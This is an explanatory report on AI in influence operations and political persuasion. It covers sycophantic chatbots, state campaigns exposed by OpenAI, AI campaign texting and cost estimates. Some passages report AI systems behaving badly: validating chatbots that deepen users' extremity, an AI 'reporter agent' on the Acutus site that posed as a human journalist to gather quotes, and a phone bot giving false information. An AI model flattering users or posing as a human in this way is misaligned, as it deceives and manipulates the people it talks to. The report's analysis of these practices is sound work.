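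Similar effects appear in politics. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people on topics such as gun control. According to the policy website Tech Policy Press, they randomly gave participants an ordinary chatbot, one instructed to validate their views, or one instructed to challenge them. The validating chatbots made people's views more extreme and made people more certain of them.

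A companion that agrees with everything its user believes cannot also argue the user out of those beliefs. This limits operators who want to change minds, but not those who want to make existing supporters more committed or push a divided public further apart.

### From attachment to control

The claim that an operator can steer attached users depends on several steps, and the evidence for them is uneven.

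| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A moderately friendly AI makes people more attached | Measured by Kirk and colleagues, who assigned friendliness at random |
| Attached people confide in the AI and act on its advice | Partly measured, through small differences in what people said about themselves |
| Attached people adopt the AI's opinions more readily | Assumed |
| An operator can push opinions without spoiling the relationship | Assumed |

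The third step has some indirect support. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki, 2025), people discussed a topic with two AI agents, one that argued for a position and one that listened alongside them. Attitudes changed most when the discussion followed an icebreaker chat and the second agent was persuaded. The icebreaker may have built rapport, but it was brief, and the result also depended on social pressure from the second agent. *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025), a summary of work at the UK AI Security Institute, treats persuasion and relationship-seeking as separate capabilities. This seems wise, since a model could be good at one and poor at the other.

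The best argument for taking AI companions seriously as a channel of influence is that operators usually struggle to get people to talk, while companion users return by choice, often daily. This would let an operator repeat a message before its effect fades. Users also reveal a lot about themselves. In the month-long trial, people rated their comfort in sharing personal thoughts at 68 out of 100 on average, even though many were talking with a cold AI.

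Influence through emotional attachment could reach well beyond the users of companion apps. A third of the trial's participants had used AI for company or emotional support in the previous year, mostly general assistants such as ChatGPT. The company that runs such an assistant can change how it behaves for all users at once, and a government might own or pressure that company. Users can feel such changes deeply. De Freitas and colleagues note that Replika's users reported something like grief when the company removed erotic role play.

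That episode also shows that users notice when a companion changes, which counts against the idea. People who come for comfort may resent a companion that starts to campaign, and the needy replies in the goodbye experiments show that a clumsy push can quickly put people off. An operator could avoid this by being subtle, but subtle persuasion may have little effect. In the field experiment on stealth persuasion, people used a chatbot for four weeks before it began to slip in arguments, and *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* reports only a tiny shift in their views. However, that chatbot was a general assistant, and its users may have felt little attachment to it.

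So far, the evidence that attachment makes people easier to influence is strongest for companies that want their users' time and money, because experiments have measured that kind of influence directly. For political operators, an AI companion seems better suited to mobilizing people who already agree than to converting opponents. It would tend to affirm its users' views anyway, and the petition experiments found that a request to act worked mainly on existing supporters. We don't yet know whether such a request works better when it comes from an AI the user is fond of.

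## What have governments done with AI in influence operations?

Most of the state operations that investigators have exposed aimed at the general public, though a few, such as "Silver Lining Playbook", targeted specific people. The operators mainly used AI for office work, such as translating, drafting posts and articles, and writing reports to superiors. These operations bear little resemblance to an AI companion that slowly wins over its user. The ones that spread widely did so through popular accounts, front organisations or real news outlets, and people had to build these or persuade others to give them access. Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI, so it shows more about how operators use ChatGPT than about how they use other models.

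### China's "cyber special operations"

In February 2026, OpenAI described a ChatGPT user it had banned and linked to Chinese law enforcement. The user mainly wanted help polishing status reports on what they called "cyber special operations", a long-running effort to silence critics of the Communist Party and influence opinion abroad. According to the user, 300 people worked on this in one province, and other provinces had similar teams. They used thousands of accounts, many of them fake, on more than 300 foreign platforms.

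According to the user's reports, AI did much of the monitoring, profiling, translation and writing. The teams reportedly used mostly open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, rather than ChatGPT. These included the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI couldn't confirm which models the teams used, but the posts it later found online didn't seem to come from its own models.

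The user asked ChatGPT for more than editing once, in mid-October 2025, when they wanted help planning a campaign against Sanae Takaichi. Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's first female prime minister, had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia. The plan included fake complaints from foreign residents, accusations of far-right ties, and attempts to stir up anger about living costs and American tariffs. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

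That report named a hashtag, so OpenAI's investigators searched for it. They found memes on X, the art site Pixiv and the blogging service Blogspot, most of which had drawn no reaction. The most popular meme on Pixiv had 108 views, and no video on a related YouTube channel had more than four views. Some of the material may have disappeared before the investigators searched, since the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

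The user also reported that their unit had made over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 (0.3%) had received more than 300 shares or comments. This is more believable than most claims in such reports, because a subordinate has little reason to understate success.

OpenAI gave the effort no Breakout category, and the scale would suit only part of it. Many of the operators' tactics targeted individual dissidents, and such harassment can work without reaching a wider audience. The operators posted a fake obituary and gravestone photos for the activist Jie Lijian, who was alive. They claimed to have filed thousands of complaints with X about another critic, Hui Bo, after provoking him into arguments. X had restricted Hui's account by November 2025, though OpenAI couldn't tell whether the complaints were the reason. According to the user, operators also posed as US immigration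 officials to warn a dissident, and plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's family.

The link to Chinese law enforcement is fairly well supported. The user described a website called "pro-Japan exhibition hall" that published dissidents' personal details. OpenAI had found a site with the same name in 2024 and tied it to Spamouflage, the network that Nimmo used as an example of Category Two. Meta had already traced Spamouflage to people associated with Chinese law enforcement.

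There is also outside evidence of a campaign against Takaichi. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) described a pro-Beijing network in which one cluster of accounts portrayed Takaichi as corrupt and militaristic, while another accused the United States of rigging an election in Honduras. This doesn't show that the same unit ran both campaigns. The staff numbers come only from the user.

### Two campaigns about American technology

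OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two smaller Chinese efforts. In one, which OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon", operators had ChatGPT turn real news stories about rising electricity prices into short comments and comic strips that blamed AI data centres for raising ordinary families' bills. Fake accounts then posted the comments and comics on X, alongside links to legitimate articles. The operators deceived readers largely by posing as Americans from many backgrounds, including immigrant workers, students and mothers.

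The operators also used ChatGPT to write code that automated logins and to edit reports on how to keep fake accounts running. One report about Facebook recommended building up believable everyday personas, buying advertisements and keeping backup accounts. OpenAI thought the operators were probably a social media team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients.

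The other campaign, "Tech and Tariffs", produced comments and cartoons about American trade policy. Its operators specified that the cartoons should show President Trump and leave out China's leader, Xi Jinping. The attribution is weaker for this campaign because OpenAI relied largely on the users' vocabulary, which resembled that of China's public security system, and couldn't establish which institution they worked for.

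OpenAI rated the activity Category One. It found little or no engagement with most posts and no sign that they had spread beyond the operators' own accounts.

OpenAI has an interest in associating opposition to data centres with Beijing, because it depends on data centres and believed that accounts connected to "Tech and Tariffs" had spread false stories about stolen ChatGPT data. Its evidence doesn't support such a link beyond these few accounts. Its own investigator, Nimmo, told CyberScoop that the operation had jumped onto "a genuine and pre-existing domestic debate".

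### Russia's popular accounts and borrowed experts

Russian operators have had more success, partly because some of them already had an audience. Rybar, a Russian network, has about 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel. In its February 2026 report, OpenAI linked a group of ChatGPT accounts to Rybar, though not directly to the Russian state. The users wrote and translated posts for Rybar's own channels and produced batches of English comments that appeared on X and Telegram accounts with no declared connection to Rybar. OpenAI couldn't establish how the comments got there.

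One batch of tweets suggests that a post's reach depends on the following of the account that publishes it. A user generated seven tweets with a single request, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The most successful got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least successful got 57 views on an account with 827 followers.

View counts differed by a factor of about 2,600 and follower counts by a factor of about 725, so audience size accounts for much of the gap. The rest could come from the wording, the timing or X's recommendation system. Six tweets are too few to separate those influences, but they make it hard to attribute the difference in views to the AI's writing.

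The same user had ChatGPT edit what appeared to be a proposal for an election interference team in Africa that would use local agents and large events. The most ambitious project had a budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had carried out these plans. It put the operation at the top of Category Three because its posts spread widely on social media but not into the mainstream press.

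An operator without a following can try to borrow credibility. The campaign behind the "Svetofor coalition" error, which OpenAI exposed in August 2026, promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel. The institute's website listed famous academics such as Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky, and it published a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia.

OpenAI checked 36 articles that the site linked to its experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One, on migration, carried the name of an Australian professor of food science. The operation mainly used ChatGPT to write social media posts advertising the site's articles.

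The site listed at least three current or former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Brandt writes in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that none of them had heard of the institute. The institute published an angry statement disputing the press coverage, but didn't address UNICEF's denial that it was a partner.

The ChatGPT accounts very likely originated in Russia, but it is less clear who was behind the institute. A handful of real people in Israel may have represented it at conferences, and OpenAI couldn't determine how they were connected to the Russian operators. Most posts had few views, although the campaign's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. Brandt finds the credible-looking institution more notable than the campaign's reach, and OpenAI notes that operators can expand such assets over time.

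Another Russian operation got its articles into real news outlets. A user, probably in Russia and following a manager's instructions, had ChatGPT write commentary on African politics that praised Russia and criticised Ukraine and the West. African news sites published many such pieces under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from Norway's University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with this byline but no credible evidence that Godsin existed. A photo of "Godsin" also appeared on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg.

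The operation did badly on social media, where its most popular Facebook page had about 3,000 followers before Meta removed it. The articles it placed were enough for a low Category Four rating.

### "Dark Clark" and the schools in Peru

The widest-reaching operation that OpenAI has exposed used AI mainly for paperwork. OpenAI named it "Dark Clark", after an invented woman, Mia Clark, in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026). The accounts originated in Russia and targeted several Latin American countries, mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation there.

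The operators reported that they emailed schools in Lima in May 2026 while posing as the regional education authority. The email told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. Stories about the events then appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that one of the Polish stories prompted a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on Bandera's supporters.

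Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that OpenAI rated this operation Category Five, a level it had not seen in any earlier operation. The rating depends on a chain of events, some better documented than others. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place, and the politician's reaction was public. It is harder to verify that the fake email caused the event, because the main evidence is what the operators told their superiors. OpenAI found that the same people had elsewhere taken credit for things they hadn't done.

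The Russian operators used a front organisation called the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on relations between India and Latin America (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). People in the region did research for it, apparently unaware that they were working for Russians. The operators paid salaries in Mia Clark's name, and the centre published more than 60 articles, many containing original research (Lautman, 2026, *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*).

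It is unclear what the operators gained from honest studies of the Indian diaspora. They may have wanted to build a reputation they could use later, or to gain access to the experts the researchers interviewed. Russia had tried something similar before language models were in wide use. In 2020, people linked to the Internet Research Agency ran a publication that posed as an independent news outlet.

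In most cases, OpenAI didn't see its models producing the operation's public material. When the models did produce it, the material included fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of these circulated online, and at least some of the false claims spread far enough to draw fact-checks and official denials.

OpenAI did not attribute "Dark Clark" to an organisation, but it saw possible links to one called Politology. Lautman cites the journalists' network Forbidden Stories, which used leaked documents to argue that Russia's foreign intelligence service had taken over Politology. Part of the evidence for a link is that the "Dark Clark" operators claimed credit for Politology's earlier work, including an invented story that Argentina's president had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. The operators might have belonged to Politology, or, given their habits, they might have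 been claiming somebody else's success.

### Iran's invented journalists

"Bogus Bylines", an Iranian network that OpenAI shut down in the same month, used AI much more for its public work. It used ChatGPT to polish long English articles about the US-Iran conflict and to draft emails offering them to editors. Antoniuk reports that roughly a dozen outlets, one with nearly two million Facebook followers, carried the articles between July 2025 and October 2026. According to The Straits Times, the network's personas posted more once the war began in 2026.

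Some of these placements were easier to get than others. Anyone can post in the community section of Daily Kos, an American news site, and one of the seven invented journalists appeared there. Middle East Monitor, a British outlet, published at least 21 articles by four of the seven, according to an NBC News count that NPR cites.

The same operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of comments in English and Persian, which drew few likes or replies. OpenAI rated the articles Category Four and the comments Category Two. Because the same people used the same AI for both, the difference is further evidence that reach depends on where a message appears.

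Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had let the Iranians produce language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which they would have struggled to do a few years ago. Editors must still have found the topic and the supposed author acceptable, but they probably would have rejected a badly written article.

It is uncertain whether the Iranian government was behind any of this. The accounts appeared to originate in Iran, and their users mostly wrote in Persian, but OpenAI thought the activity looked like a commercial campaign for hire and couldn't identify the company or its client. When a contractor runs an operation, it can be hard to tell whether a government ordered it. OpenAI (2025) described a Russian operation that promoted a news brand called Newstop Africa and also made advertisements for unlicensed online gambling,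 which suggests a business with several customers.

### Democracies and their contractors

Democratic governments also run influence operations, but much less is publicly known about their use of AI. The best-known case involves Stoic, an Israeli firm. KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel* reports that Stoic used OpenAI's models to write and edit articles and comments for Instagram, Facebook and X, and to invent people and biographies for the accounts that posted them. Some of the activity targeted elections in India. Meta banned the firm and sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

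The New York Times reported in 2024 that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had paid for a campaign by the company Stoic. The ministry denied paying for it. The campaign doesn't seem to have gained much from AI. In *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), which covered Stoic, OpenAI concluded that its services had not significantly increased the audience of any of the operations in the report.

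The United States wanted online influence tools long before language models existed. *U.S. Influence Operations* (DiResta and Perrino, 2022) describes a 2008 request to suppliers from US Special Operations Command for "web-based influence products and tools" that could be spread around the world quickly and on demand to serve American goals. The command has reportedly since taken an interest in AI tools for influencing audiences. This interest indicates what the command would like to buy, but it does not show that the command has used AI to deceive anyone.

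The Carnegie Endowment's *What Makes An Influence Operation Malign* proposes three criteria that can apply to any government: how transparent the operation's origin is, the quality of its content, and what it asks the audience to do. A polio vaccination drive that a government runs under its own name passes all three. Stoic's invented commenters and the Chinese accounts posing as American mothers both fail on transparency.

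An operation can also do well on one criterion and badly on another. The Social Research Center published apparently genuine research but hid who paid for it, so someone who judged only whether its articles were true, and not their origin, would miss the deception. Judging operations only by which government was responsible would make it tempting to excuse Stoic.

### Why some operations spread further

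Set side by side, OpenAI's ratings rise as operators move from new fake accounts towards audiences that already exist.

| Operation | How its content reached people | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|
| "Data Center Bandwagon" and "Tech and Tariffs" | Fake accounts on X | One |
| "Bogus Bylines", comments | Batches of social media comments | Two |
| International Burke Institute | Its own website, social media accounts and Telegram channels | Low Three |
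| Rybar | Accounts with large followings | High Three |
| "Dr Manuel Godsin" | African news sites | Low Four |
| "Bogus Bylines", articles | Small and medium-sized news outlets | Four |
| "Dark Clark", the Peruvian schools | Schools, then the press, then a politician | Five |

According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI also concluded from the 30 covert operations it had exposed by October 2026 that operations tend to reach further when they get their content into real media than when they rely on fake accounts. OpenAI's *Operation “Sponsored Discontent”* (2025) describes a case in which users, probably in China, used ChatGPT to write Spanish-language articles that appeared on Latin American news sites.

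However, the scale itself produces part of this pattern. An operation that places an article in a real news outlet scores four almost by definition, even if hardly anyone reads it. A Rybar tweet with 150,000 views may well have reached more people than most of Godsin's articles. The tweets from a single batch are better evidence that audience matters, because that comparison uses actual views.

AI helps most with the steps that used to require a fluent writer. That saves labour everywhere, and in the Iranian case it may have got an article published that would otherwise have been rejected. It helped much less with the rest of the work, because people still had to think of the trick with the schools, recruit the researchers and pay them. OpenAI, quoted by Antoniuk, said the Russian and Iranian cases "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age".

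### What AI companies don't see

That verdict may underestimate AI, because a company sees only what people do with its own models, and operators often use models from several companies. The user who wrote Godsin-style articles also asked ChatGPT for help with images in Google's Gemini. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) links an operation exposed by Anthropic to the actor behind "A2Z", which OpenAI had disrupted the year before. OpenAI made the connection only because Anthropic had published its findings.

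The Chinese law enforcement user's ChatGPT activity fits the claim that operators use AI mostly for reports to their bosses. But the reports that ChatGPT polished described other models writing content and profiling targets on local computers, where no company could watch. The same may be true of "Dark Clark". OpenAI didn't see its own models produce most of the public material, but a different model could have.

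Operators' reports have the opposite weakness, since their writers want to impress someone and may exaggerate. OpenAI warned that the claims of the "Dark Clark" team could not be taken "at face value", and it checked them against published articles where it could. Such checks work for public posts and news stories, but not for claims that harassment made a dissident give up or that operators sent a platform forged court documents in the hope of a takedown.

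The operators who get caught are also probably not typical. Linvill told NPR that the Russian staff had used AI as a shortcut and that this had helped expose them. A more disciplined team would keep its plans and progress reports off an American company's servers. Published cases therefore probably overrepresent careless operators, and perhaps unsuccessful ones.

The choice of cases may also be biased by country. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia or China, so anyone using its models there is breaking its rules, whatever they write. It also describes its mission partly as protecting democratic societies from authoritarian regimes. An American or European agency that used a commercial model under contract, or ran one on its own computers, would be much less likely to appear in such a report. The shortage of Western cases is therefore poor evidence that Western governments don't use AI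 in influence operations.

Companies fill some of these gaps by sharing information. After OpenAI shared what it knew about the Burke Institute, Meta removed related activity from Facebook and Instagram. Meta also found that the operators had tried to plant made-up papers by fictitious authors on real academic websites. Brandt, a former director of the US government's centre on foreign influence, argues that AI companies see activity that platforms and governments may miss, so they should publish threat reports as routinely as social media companies do.

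Evidence from outside the companies is rarer, but leaked files and financial records can show who gives the orders, which a chat history seldom does. According to Lautman, the research group All Eyes on Wagner found invoices in 2026 showing that Politology, an organisation with reported ties to Russian intelligence, had paid for both ChatGPT and Claude. The invoices were tied to a man who coordinated Politology's work in the Central African Republic. They don't show what its staff asked the models to do.

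## How do companies and political campaigns use AI to sway people?

Political campaigns and companies can use AI under their own names, without the fake accounts and front organisations that most state operators rely on. Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, dozens of campaigns used language models to exchange texts with voters, though only about one text in a hundred seems to have started a conversation. Other groups worked covertly. An AI posing as a reporter apparently gathered quotes for one news site, and a hired network wrote articles about an alleged cult leader and comments on those articles.

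### Text conversations with voters

Convos, which launched in 2025, is one of several companies that sell AI conversations to campaigns. It worked on 10 campaigns that year and about 50 more by July 2026, according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026). Its service works roughly like this:

1. The campaign supplies the candidate's biography, policies and event details, and Convos sets up a model to answer from them, as Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* explains.
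2. Selected voters get a short opening text that introduces the sender and asks a question. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told NPR that across the industry a person nearly always writes and sends this first message.
3. If the voter replies, the model takes over. Convos says it answers within 30 seconds, in any language, and voters can text the same number again at any time during the campaign.
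4. The campaign learns which questions, concerns and frustrations come up most often, Convos' co-founder Tom Carroll told Deseret News (2026).

The largest documented use was in Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026. Defend Our Courts, a group that supported the liberal judge Chris Taylor, had Convos text voters it had identified as undecided. The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that more than 1.1 million people received a message and over 10,000, or about 0.9%, replied (*Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election*, 2026). Chen and colleagues got almost exactly the same response rate to their paid Meta advertisement.

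Another firm, Vector Political, told NPR that it had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, again about one for every 100 texts. Marty Santalucia, a partner at the firm, also said that 5% to 10% of people respond. Both figures could be right if campaigns text the same people several times, or if many of the responses are only requests to stop. Of those who respond, 10% to 20% exchange ten or more texts, and a few continue for hours.

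Taylor won easily, but there seems to be no published comparison of the voters Convos texted with similar voters it didn't. A rough calculation suggests the conversations had little effect on the result. If 10,000 conversations had moved voters by 13 points, as Chen and colleagues' first chatbot did on college fees, they would have won Taylor about 1,300 votes. This estimate is probably too high, because some replies were surely brief and it can be harder to change people's minds about a candidate than about a policy.

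Campaigns may benefit more from what voters tell them. "We're listening at a scale that campaigns have never listened at before", Santalucia told NPR. But the 1% of people who chat with a campaign's bot are unlikely to resemble the other 99%, so a campaign that rewrote its message to suit the 1% could misjudge the rest.

Some candidates use AI to write letters to voters instead of conversing with them. Letters can deliver a message without a reply, but they can't answer objections. Government Technology describes a Democratic congressional candidate named Kloiber, who built an app with a friend using his own writing and speeches. Tens of thousands of voters got letters that mentioned their work, neighbourhood or voting history and linked it to a bill he planned to file.

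### Do voters know they are texting an AI?

Convos encourages its clients to disclose the AI in the first text, and some states require it. In Wisconsin, one message introduced its sender as "a virtual assistant standing by to answer your questions". Convos' other co-founder, Andrew Missey, told Campaigns & Elections that some people write more when they know they are talking to an AI, though he called this evidence anecdotal. Santalucia said clients prefer not to publicise the tool, partly because nobody knows how the public will react.

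Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, tested that reaction on 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain. Participants imagined a campaign contacting them about an issue they cared about. The researchers randomly varied whether the contact came from a person or a chatbot, and whether its stated purpose was to inform or to persuade. People found the chatbot less acceptable, less beneficial and more of a threat to their freedom to make up their own minds. They also trusted the organisation behind it less and felt more inclined to avoid campaigns in future.

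The chatbot did clearly worse in both countries on five of the six measures, all except willingness to take part. That exception is consistent with Missey's observation. People disapproved similarly of an openly persuasive purpose even when the campaigner was human, which gives campaigns a reason to describe persuasion as information.

A chatbot doesn't seem to be more persuasive when it hides that it is an AI. In their first experiment, Chen and colleagues had the chatbot introduce itself as an AI to some participants and as a human to others. Its effect on opinions was the same in both groups immediately after the chat and nearly the same five weeks later. A campaign that discloses its bot may therefore lose some goodwill, but it probably loses little influence over the people who still talk to it.

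A bot can also embarrass the candidate it represents. Nathan Rifkin, whose company Scale to Win sells organising tools to progressive groups, told NPR that people can lead chatbots into saying horrific things, which is worse when the bot uses the candidate's voice. Swenson reported in *Congressional candidate's voter outreach tool is latest AI experiment* that Ashley, an AI phone caller tested before the 2024 elections, described a Pennsylvania candidate's positions accurately but gave false information once the conversation moved off that subject.

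### What it costs to persuade one voter

*The era of AI persuasion in elections is about to begin*, a 2025 essay in MIT Technology Review, put the cost of using AI to message every American voter below $1 million. Chen and colleagues estimated something else, the cost of each person whose opinion changes. They arrived at $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with video advertisements. The version in the Journal of Experimental Political Science gives $48 to $75, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*

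The calculation is a single division:

cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person ÷ share of people reached who change their opinion

Chen and colleagues spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements that offered no reward, and 55 people started a conversation with the chatbot. Each conversation cost $3.68, including five cents to run the model. In their experiment, the chatbot's effect after five weeks was about 5 percentage points, so they assumed that persuading one person takes 20 conversations, which would cost about $74.

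| How people are reached | Cost per person | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement for a chat, no reward | $3.68 | 5 pp | $74 |
| Meta advertisement offering $1 to chat | $2.64 | 5 pp | $53 |
| Prolific, the paid survey site | $2.39 | 5 pp | $48 |
| YouTube video advertisement that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 pp | $100 |

Computing makes up about 1% to 2% of the cost of each conversation. If the model had been free, the $74 would have fallen to $73. Chats with 130 million Americans, about half of all adults, would cost $6.5 million to run at five cents each. Recruiting them all at Prolific's price would raise the total to about $311 million, and Prolific has only around 110,000 active users in the United States.

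The chatbot's lower price depends on assumptions that favor it. The effect of the teacher's video had lasted as well as the chatbot's, but Chen and colleagues used the lowest of the experts' estimates for the video, assuming that only 1% of its effect would survive outside the study, while assuming that the chatbot would keep all of its effect. At the experts' median estimate of 14%, a YouTube advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. If the chatbot lost just over half of its effect, even the cheapest way of recruiting people would cost more than $100 per persuaded voter.

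Chen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They also found that people recruited through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than those recruited through Prolific, so some loss is likely. Newer models would partly make up for that loss. In the 2026 experiments by Chen, Kalla and Le, the immediate effect on the same policy was about one and a half times as large. If the same share of that effect lasted, the price per persuaded voter would fall by roughly a third.

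The researchers concluded that traditional advertising is easier to scale up. They estimated that a month of YouTube advertisements could reach 42 million people and persuade 21,000, while chatting with every American on Prolific would persuade 5,500. But showing the Meta advertisement to 130 million adults might persuade 57,000, nearly as many per person reached as YouTube. Advertising is clearly ahead only if its effect shrinks less than the most pessimistic expert expected. At the median estimate, the same YouTube campaign would persuade about 294,000 people.

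These "persuaded voters" all changed their minds about a policy, and nobody checked how they voted. Lin and colleagues found much smaller shifts in their American presidential experiment, so winning a vote for a candidate would probably cost more.

Companies that want sales also have to get people to talk to their AI. In the donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI raised about 21p more per person than a neutral chat did. That would not have covered the $2.39 it cost to bring one person to a chatbot through Prolific, although people could give no more than their £1 bonus. A car dealer might earn enough from one sale to pay for hundreds of conversations. For cheaper goods, it makes more sense to put the AI where customers already are. A persuasive model also doesn't guarantee a sale. In the Google DeepMind experiments, instructing Gemini to manipulate people did not get them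 to invest more of their bonus.

### The reporter who didn't exist

In April 2026, "Michael Chen", who said he was a reporter for a news site called The Wire by Acutus, emailed Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode to ask for comment on an AI bill in Tennessee. He had already chosen the headline and offered only written questions. Calvin forwarded the email to Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that investigates AI companies. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* describes a similar email "Chen" sent in February for a story about "escalating anti-AI radicalism".

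*The reporters at this news site are AI bots* (Johnston, 2026) found no sign of a reporter by that name at Acutus, a news site that listed no editors or authors. Johnston ran all 94 of the site's articles through an AI detector, which classed 69% as fully AI-written, 28% as partly AI-written and three articles as human-written.

The site's own code was stronger evidence. Acutus had accidentally left parts of its editing software in a file that every visitor's browser downloads. The software had a button for generating a draft, a box for suggested questions for an "AI interviewer", and references to a "reporter agent". The public database behind the homepage also recorded how each article was made. The typical article went through its corrections in 44 seconds and was online 10 seconds later. The automated reviewer still rated 42 of the articles as needing revision overall.

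Johnston inferred from this that "Michael Chen" was the AI interviewer. At least one expert seems to have answered such a request in good faith. Joseph Fuller, a professor at Harvard Business School, wrote on LinkedIn that he was pleased to share his thoughts with what he called a production of independent journalists.

It is harder to establish who was behind the site. Johnston traced a series of connections towards OpenAI, some much better supported than others.

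| Connection | Evidence |
|---|---|
| From Acutus to Novus Public Affairs, a Republican publicity firm | Its president, Patrick Hynes, wrote or shared two of the only four posts on X that linked to Acutus. Articles favoured Novus clients, and one quoted Hynes himself. |
| From Novus to Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm | Novus listed it as a client. |
| From Targeted Victory to Leading the Future, a $125 million political fund that opposes much AI regulation | Targeted Victory's chief executive co-founded the fund. |
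| From Leading the Future to OpenAI | OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is one of the fund's main donors. |

Landymore called the links to OpenAI circumstantial in *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*. Leading the Future then confirmed part of the story in a statement quoted by Obsolete, a publication critical of OpenAI. The fund said an outside vendor had apparently used Acutus without the fund's knowledge, and that it had ended the relationship.

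So a contractor for Leading the Future probably did use the site. The statement doesn't show that the fund ordered any articles, and it doesn't mention OpenAI. OpenAI denies giving the fund any money or support and says that Brockman donated in a personal capacity. Obsolete doubts this because OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, helped set up the fund. It also reports that the head of the fund's sister organisation, Build American AI, called OpenAI a funder in a text to a journalist, which OpenAI disputed. None of this is evidence that OpenAI knew about Acutus.

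The site reached almost nobody and has published nothing since Johnston exposed it, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026). But it may have been aimed at AI models as well as human readers. Johnston found files on the site that invited AI models to collect its articles, which could then appear in a chatbot's answers.

Acutus could also put pressure on people even if nobody read its articles. One article criticised John Sherman, an AI-safety advocate, for saying on a podcast that people would burn down data centres if they understood the risks of AI. Acutus listed the clients of Sherman's video production firm and said it had asked each whether they would keep working with the firm. Such inquiries could drive clients away.

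### "Trolling Stone"

Hired operators can also use AI to supply an audience. In February 2026, OpenAI described a campaign about Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina. The operators worked from several countries, including Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, and those in Pakistan had links to a business that runs such campaigns for pay. Most of the material defended Rudnev or attacked Argentina's courts, but OpenAI did not name a client.

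In October 2025, the operators registered six Facebook pages that posed as Argentine news outlets. They used ChatGPT to write short general news stories for the pages and to translate articles about Rudnev from Russian into Argentinian Spanish. They also used it to write comments on the articles from other accounts in the network, so that visitors would see people apparently discussing them. OpenAI named the operation "Trolling Stone" because its accounts also posted complaints about Rolling Stone's Argentine edition under the magazine's posts about music. The magazine had called Rudnev an "extravagant guru".

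The Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers, and most posts got fewer than ten reactions. OpenAI still rated the operation a low Category Four because some of its articles appeared on regional Argentine news sites, though OpenAI couldn't establish how they got there.

OpenAI thought the operation aimed more to look popular than to become popular. The instructions to its staff fit that view. Each fake account had to post 20 times a day, and managers wanted daily progress reports. A contractor can meet targets like these without persuading anyone, and AI makes them easier to meet. The client may have been among those misled about how much support Rudnev had.

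### Where advertising ends

Firms that sell AI texting see it as a form of ordinary canvassing. Carroll told NPR that Convos offers "the greatest volunteer you've ever had", and told Deseret News that it is just as much a tool for voters, who can get an answer whenever they have a question. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, told CBS News for *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) that he is "personally pretty against AI", but he used it because he wanted people to feel that his campaign was listening. Campaigns with little money may have the most to gain, since they can't pay staff to answer thousands of messages.

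This is a good defence if voters understand who is talking to them and why, but the Wisconsin campaign was only partly clear about that. Joe Bachman, a co-founder of Defend Our Courts, told Wisconsin Public Radio that the aim was to educate voters, but the group had targeted undecided voters and wanted them to vote for Taylor. Carroll said the assistant relied only on information from Defend Our Courts. Like the prosecutor who chose which tests to order, such a bot can mislead without lying. Voters may not expect a "virtual assistant" that invites questions to be as one-sided as a campaign leaflet.

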